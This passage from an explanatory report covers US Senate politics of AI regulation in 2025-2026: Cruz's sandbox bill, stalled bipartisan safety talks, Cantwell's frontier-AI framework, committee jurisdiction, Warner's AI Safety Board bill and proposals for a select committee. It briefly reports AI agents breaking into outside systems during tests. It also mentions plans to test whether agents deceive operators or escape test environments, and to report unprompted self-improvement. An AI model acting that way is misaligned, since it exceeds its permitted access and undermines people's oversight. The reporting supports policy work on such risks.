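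Cruz said that "a regulatory sandbox is not a free pass" and that AI companies would still have to follow the same laws as everyone else, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). This is true of any law the waiver doesn't cover. The bill doesn't preempt state law, for example, so the trucking company would still have to obey state safety rules. But the purpose of a waiver is to free one company from a rule that its competitors must follow. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told Roll Call that the bill would give developers "roving permission" to violate consumer protection and civil rights rules.

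The bill's definition of economic risk supports part of Venzke's criticism. The definition covers likely "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer". A delivery robot that damages a parked car would clearly count, but an AI system that leaks customers' private data or wrongly denies them a service might not.

### The 2026 talks with Klobuchar and Thune

By the summer of 2026, Cruz was also negotiating a bill on the dangers of the most advanced AI systems. His partners were Klobuchar, a Democrat on the committee, and Thune, who had chaired Commerce before Wicker and was now Senate majority leader. Cruz could schedule the markup and Thune could schedule the floor vote, so their bill had a better chance than most. Cantwell, the ranking member, was not part of the negotiations.

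Senate negotiators were considering a "duty of care", a legal obligation for AI developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask a company to prove that it was taking those steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), which relied on a Senate aide and a lobbyist. Such a duty sets a general goal and lets each company choose its methods. That makes it flexible in a fast-moving field, but developers and the government could disagree about what is reasonable until regulators or courts decide.

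In July, the senators were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put it on hold, according to a Newsquawk summary of Punchbowl News reporting. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosure of the risks from AI systems. It also objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing enforcement power to obtain injunctions, which are orders to stop a particular activity. On July 30, Klobuchar said that she and Thune would advance a bill "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*).

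Pressure for a bill grew in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced he was leaving the industry and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Several AI agents had also broken into outside systems during tests that year. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and lobbied congressional offices to act. Cruz confirmed on the television program *The View* that he was working with Thune and Klobuchar on legislation about "catastrophic risks", Rozen reported for Reuters. People close to the talks expected a bill as early as the following week and saw it as the only realistic chance before the midterm elections, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026).

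However, the senators still had to settle how far the bill should go. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that Cantwell publicly raised concerns about it that same week. Preemption was another difficulty. Cruz said that a federal standard would need to address the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", but most Democrats had opposed his 2025 moratorium because it displaced state protections. Meanwhile, Blackburn was negotiating a separate preemption package with the White House. Her spokesperson told Axios in June that it would include protections for children online and for people whose voices or likenesses AI systems copy.

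The talks had stalled by September 29. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz and Klobuchar said the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," he added.

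As of early December, news outlets had not reported a markup of the bill. Cruz can still hold one until the new Congress convenes on January 3, but even a successful vote would leave the Senate and House little time to pass the bill. Bloomberg Government's *Senate's Tech Policy Heavyweights Eye Exit, Signaling New Era* (2026) named Klobuchar among the senators expected to leave Congress, so the talks may also lose their Democratic partner.

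### Cantwell's framework and her differences with Cruz

Cantwell published her own plan on October 7, 2026, with six principles and no legislative text. Under the plan, NIST would write enforceable safety standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, including through cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control. An independent auditor would have to confirm that a system met the standards before its developer released it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

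Testing would continue after that audit, shared between the government and outside experts. A Democratic committee aide told Roll Call that checking whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon may need national security experts, while a private evaluator could test whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape a test environment. Developers would also have to report safety incidents, such as "unsafe recursive self-improvement", meaning that a model improves itself or builds other models without a person telling it to.

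This is a large change from the Future of AI Innovation Act, which Cantwell had cosponsored months earlier and which relies on voluntary standards. It would also change NIST's role. The agency has long depended on companies' cooperation, and some might share less if its standards could lead to penalties. The framework doesn't settle who would impose those penalties. The aide said they could be civil or criminal, depending on the violation, and that the details would come out as the plan became a bill.

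Cantwell supports binding rules because she believes managing the risks of advanced AI requires "clear safety standards, continuous testing, and reporting of serious failures". She also argues that safer systems would help the United States lead the world in AI, whereas Cruz has usually argued that heavy regulation would slow American companies, especially small ones, in their race with China. In 2025 he described a pause on state AI laws as a potential victory for "Little Tech" and small businesses, according to CFO Dive. Cantwell called the same proposal a "brand-new shield against litigation and state regulation" for AI and social media companies, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*.

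Cruz and Cantwell had moved closer on testing by the fall of 2026. Cruz said he wanted a role for "independent judges" in AI safety, and Cantwell's plan depends on independent auditors. Preemption is probably the harder issue. Cruz wants a federal standard to deal with state laws, and none of Cantwell's six principles would override them. A compromise could combine binding federal tests with limits on state rules for the same risks, but each senator would have to accept something they have resisted.

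### The change of Senate control

Democrats won control of the Senate on November 3, 2026 (PBS News, *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races*, 2026), so the committee will have a Democratic chair in the next Congress. Cantwell, the current ranking member and a former chair, is the obvious candidate, and Roll Call wrote in October about her possible return. But the Senate will not formally appoint committee chairs until after the new Congress begins.

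Until then, Cruz controls the agenda. On December 4, Cantwell wrote to him and Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott to request a joint hearing with Commerce Secretary Lutnick on December 17, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Requests Senate Banking & Commerce Committees Jointly Convene Public Hearing* (2026). As chair, she could schedule a Commerce hearing herself and hold a markup of a bill based on her framework. The bill would still need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump has promised to veto Democratic priorities.

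## Other committees, ways around Commerce, and the proposed AI select committee

Whoever chairs Commerce in 2027 will control only part of the Senate's work on AI. Rule XXV gives copyright, chip exports, military research and federal spending to other committees, and senators can sometimes move AI legislation without a Commerce markup. Some Democrats also want a separate committee for AI.

### AI subjects on other committees' lists

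| Committee | AI subjects | Wording in Rule XXV |
|---|---|---|
| Judiciary | Liability, copyright, antitrust | "Judicial proceedings, civil and criminal, generally"; "Patents, copyrights, and trademarks"; "Protection of trade and commerce against unlawful restraints and monopolies" |
| Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs | Exports of AI chips | "Export controls" |
| Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Federal agencies' own use of AI | "Organization and reorganization of the executive branch of the Government" |
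| Armed Services | Military AI | "Military research and development" |
| Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) | AI at work and in schools | "Measures relating to education, labor, health, and public welfare" |
| Appropriations | Money for federal AI work | "Appropriation of the revenue for the support of the Government" |

Judiciary probably has the largest share after Commerce. It received the AI LEAD Act on liability, and one of its subcommittees held a hearing in July 2025 on AI companies' use of copyrighted works to train their models. Commerce could write a bill requiring companies to disclose their training data, but a bill deciding whether they owe authors money would go to Judiciary. Judiciary also has jurisdiction over antitrust, even though Commerce oversees the FTC, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. Judiciary therefore handled the American Innovation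 and Choice Online Act, which would stop digital platforms from favoring their own products over rivals', and approved a version in 2022.

Although the Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced chips, Rule XXV assigns the subject to the Banking Committee. At a Banking hearing on June 11, 2026, the ranking member, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, and other members called for a markup of a bipartisan bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026). Banking also took the lead in questioning Lutnick, the commerce secretary, about the chipmaker Nvidia. Senators had expected him at a public hearing on December 10, but *Lutnick agrees to closed-door Senate banking committee interview* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported on December 2 that he had agreed to a closed-door interview.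 The joint hearing that Cantwell requested two days later would let the Commerce Committee take part in the questioning.

Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs handles AI that the government buys and uses. In 2024 it approved the PREPARED for AI Act, a bill from Gary Peters and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, that would require agencies to assess an AI system's risks before buying it. The committee's chair can issue subpoenas alone. Cruz has sought the same power at Commerce, according to the *AI Primer for Congress* (2026), a guide from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI.

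Armed Services covers military AI and writes the annual defense bill. The fiscal year 2026 bill required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including systems that might match people at most tasks. Its cybersecurity work also overlaps with Commerce's work on AI safety. In the fall of 2026, Cantwell and Mike Rounds, the South Dakota Republican who chairs the Armed Services cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to Kratsios and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of a White House task force on superintelligence. The senators asked for one comprehensive approach to AI safety and AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

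The Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) Committee held a hearing in October 2025 on what AI could do for patients, workers and children. A bill to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI would normally go to HELP.

The Appropriations Committee can matter more than Commerce for a small agency program. In 2024 it gave NIST up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute, although Congress had passed no law authorizing the institute. Its subcommittee hearings also give senators a second chance to question officials. In April 2026, senators used one to question Lutnick about the delayed broadband guidance.

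A broad AI bill could involve all six committees' subjects. Even if it were referred to Commerce, the other chairs could object when it reached the floor.

### Leaders can run their own process

In 2023 Schumer, then majority leader, decided that the ordinary committee process was too slow for AI. He, Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young organized nine private meetings, the AI Insight Forums, between September and December. Cantwell, who then chaired Commerce, was not one of the organizers. More than 150 people took part, including technology executives, researchers, union leaders and civil rights advocates. The forums covered copyright, jobs, elections, national security and other subjects that fall under many different committees.

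The format let senators who were new to the subject hear from people who disagreed with each other, and no committee had to give up jurisdiction. Hawley refused to attend the first forum and criticized Schumer for closing it to the public while inviting the heads of the largest technology companies. Committee hearings, by contrast, are normally public, and members question the witnesses themselves.

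In a roadmap published in May 2024, the four senators called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defense, but they asked the relevant committees to consider legislation on most regulatory questions. The forums had no power to amend a bill or send one to the floor, so the work returned to the committees with jurisdiction. Commerce held its large AI markup eleven weeks after the roadmap was published.

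Under Senate Rule XIV, a senator can keep a new bill out of committee by objecting to further action on it after its second reading, which puts the bill directly on the Senate's calendar. This is most useful to the majority leader and the leader's allies, because the leader largely decides which bills on the calendar reach the floor. Opponents could still filibuster the bill.

Senators without a seat on Commerce have reason to appeal to the leadership. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

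### The annual defense bill

Congress has passed a defense authorization bill every year for more than 60 years. Senators often try to attach unrelated proposals to it, because few members want to vote against the whole bill. They can offer an amendment in the Armed Services Committee or on the Senate floor, or persuade House and Senate negotiators to add their proposal to the final text. The National AI Initiative Act became law as part of a defense authorization bill.

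Other committees still have some influence over this route. The negotiators usually consult the chair and ranking member of the committee with jurisdiction over an added provision, and an objection from either can be enough to keep it out. An attached provision can also be dropped late in the process, when the bill can no longer be amended.

Members of Congress have tried to pass AI measures as part of the annual defense bill. In October 2025, the Senate passed a version that included the GAIN AI Act, a proposal from Warren and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. It would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia opposed it, and negotiators left it out of the final bill that December. House Republican leaders also tried to use the defense bill to override state AI laws, a subject closer to Commerce's jurisdiction, but gave up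 for lack of support. Trump issued his executive order on state AI laws about a week later.

Supporters of chip controls tried again in 2026. On November 23, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, issued a statement about Nvidia, Lutnick and export control legislation in the new defense bill. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the statement among the Democrats' plans for investigating technology companies. On December 3, Congress was still considering stricter chip controls for the bill. If the controls stay in, they could become law without the Banking Committee markup that Warren asked for in June.

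### Unanimous consent and the AI Safety Board bill

The fastest way around a committee is to ask the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent. If no senator objects, the bill passes without a hearing or a markup.

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried this on September 29, 2026, with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, gives the bill's name, and Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes its contents. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. It would impose three main duties on frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models:

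- They would have to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before releasing it.
- They would have to put safety plans in place.
- They would have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

The 45-day rule would give the board time to examine a model while its release could still be delayed. It would also add at least six weeks to the release schedules of companies that now compete to be first. Warner called the proposal "as pared down as possible" and argued that if Congress got safety wrong, it might never deal with AI's effects on jobs or national security.

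Two Democrats on Commerce spoke in favor of Warner's bill. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a cosponsor, doubted that companies preparing for huge stock market listings would regulate themselves. That same day, Trump and technology executives met at the White House and signed a statement making every company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Andy Kim of New Jersey said the bill could be part of a wider approach to keeping control of AI.

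Cruz objected, which ended the attempt. He said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and repeated his view that a federal standard must address state laws. He also warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner" and said he was still working on his own bill with Thune and Klobuchar.

His complaint about haste was reasonable. Warner's bill had no number yet, no committee had examined its text, and a new regulator with binding powers is a lot to approve without debate. But Cruz's alternative was no more open, because he was negotiating it privately and had not released a draft. Those talks had also stalled.

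Warner was unlikely to succeed with such a contested bill, but his request put Cruz's objection on the public record. He promised to keep pushing for the bill. Around that time the Senate did pass two less contested Warner bills, one to protect health care providers from cyberattacks and one to improve customer service at the IRS.

### Two kinds of select committee

The Senate creates select committees by resolution to handle particular subjects, outside its standing committees. Some can receive bills and some can't, and how much jurisdiction an AI select committee would take from Commerce depends on which kind it is.

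The Special Committee on Aging investigates, holds hearings and publishes reports, but the Senate does not refer bills to it and it cannot report bills to the full Senate. If an AI committee worked this way, Commerce would keep all its legislation. The new panel could question company executives, build up expert staff and recommend bills, and Commerce would decide whether to mark them up.

The Select Committee on Intelligence, created in 1976, does receive bills. It handles legislation on the CIA and parts of other intelligence agencies, and some of its bills then go to another committee that shares the subject. An AI committee built on this model could take the bills on AI testing that now go to Commerce, and perhaps liability or copyright bills from Judiciary. The Senate would have the difficult task of deciding what counted as an AI bill. Software that reads medical scans, for example,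 involves AI, health care and consumer protection.

The Senate can create either kind with a simple resolution, which needs no approval from the House or the president. The resolution would set out the panel's size, powers and subjects, and would normally go through the Committee on Rules and Administration. A majority can adopt it, but opponents can filibuster, so in practice it may need 60 votes. If the resolution changed Rule XXV, ending debate would take two-thirds of the senators voting. The 1976 resolution gave the Intelligence Committee its jurisdiction separately, without changing Rule XXV.

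A joint committee has members from both the House and Senate, and both chambers must agree to create it, either by law or through a concurrent resolution, which the president does not sign. Most joint committees only study and advise. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created by law in 1946, was unusual because it also handled legislation. It dominated nuclear policy until Congress abolished it in 1977.

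The Senate has set up a temporary committee for a new technology before. In February 1958, four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, it created a special committee on space, which handled the bill establishing NASA. A permanent space committee replaced it that year, and that committee's duties moved to Commerce in 1977. A larger committee might eventually absorb an AI committee too, even a successful one.

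### The dispute over a separate AI panel

Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Thune and Schumer in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, to ask for a bipartisan select committee on AI from the start of the next Congress (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Ben Ray Luján made a similar call later that month, saying that Congress needed a dedicated institution to keep pace with the technology (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

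The idea became part of a leadership contest after the election. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Schumer for majority leader, and on November 19 John Hickenlooper wrote to both men. He said the Senate was "acting too slowly" and should consider a select committee with "the power and resources" to keep up with AI, which could "complement the work of our other relevant committees" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). That wording suggests an investigative panel, but Hickenlooper did not say whether it should receive bills.

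Luján and Hickenlooper are both ranking members of Commerce subcommittees, so they already have a say in the committee's AI work. A select committee could still give them, or other senators interested in AI, a more prominent role than a subcommittee that rarely holds markups.

Van Hollen responded by proposing a bipartisan joint committee. He argued that AI touches every standing committee in the Senate, and said the "Senate moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI. He wanted the panel to hear from experts with different views and develop legislation (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Existing committees would keep their oversight of the AI industry and get more power to carry it out. He also proposed bringing back the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress technical advice until it lost its funding in 1995.

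Cruz rejected the idea of a separate panel, saying that moving the issue "makes no sense", according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, had questions about it. Cantwell, who would have the most to lose if she returned as Commerce chair, does not appear to have taken a public position.

The case against moving AI legislation out of Commerce is partly practical. Commerce has staff who know NIST and the FTC, and it has already worked through many AI bills. A new committee would need members, staff, a budget and an agreed boundary with at least six other panels, which could take months of a two-year Congress. Supporters of a new committee can reply that Commerce also handles airlines, shipping and college sports, and that years of AI bills have produced few laws. But most of those bills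 failed because the parties disagreed or the Senate ran out of floor time, and a select committee would face both problems. An investigative panel would be easier to create, and it could hold hearings while Commerce negotiated a bill.

Schumer won the leadership vote on December 1 by 38 to 12, according to Lee (2026), in *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer*. Van Hollen can still introduce a resolution for his joint committee, but he will not control the floor. Before the vote, Schumer's spokesperson told Newsweek that the leader had been working for months with incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda for January. This suggests he will begin with the standing committees, as his roadmap did in 2024. If he later wants to create a select committee that can receive bills, he will need Republican support, because ending a filibuster takes 60 votes and Hickenlooper's letter put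 the Democrats' possible total at 56 seats.
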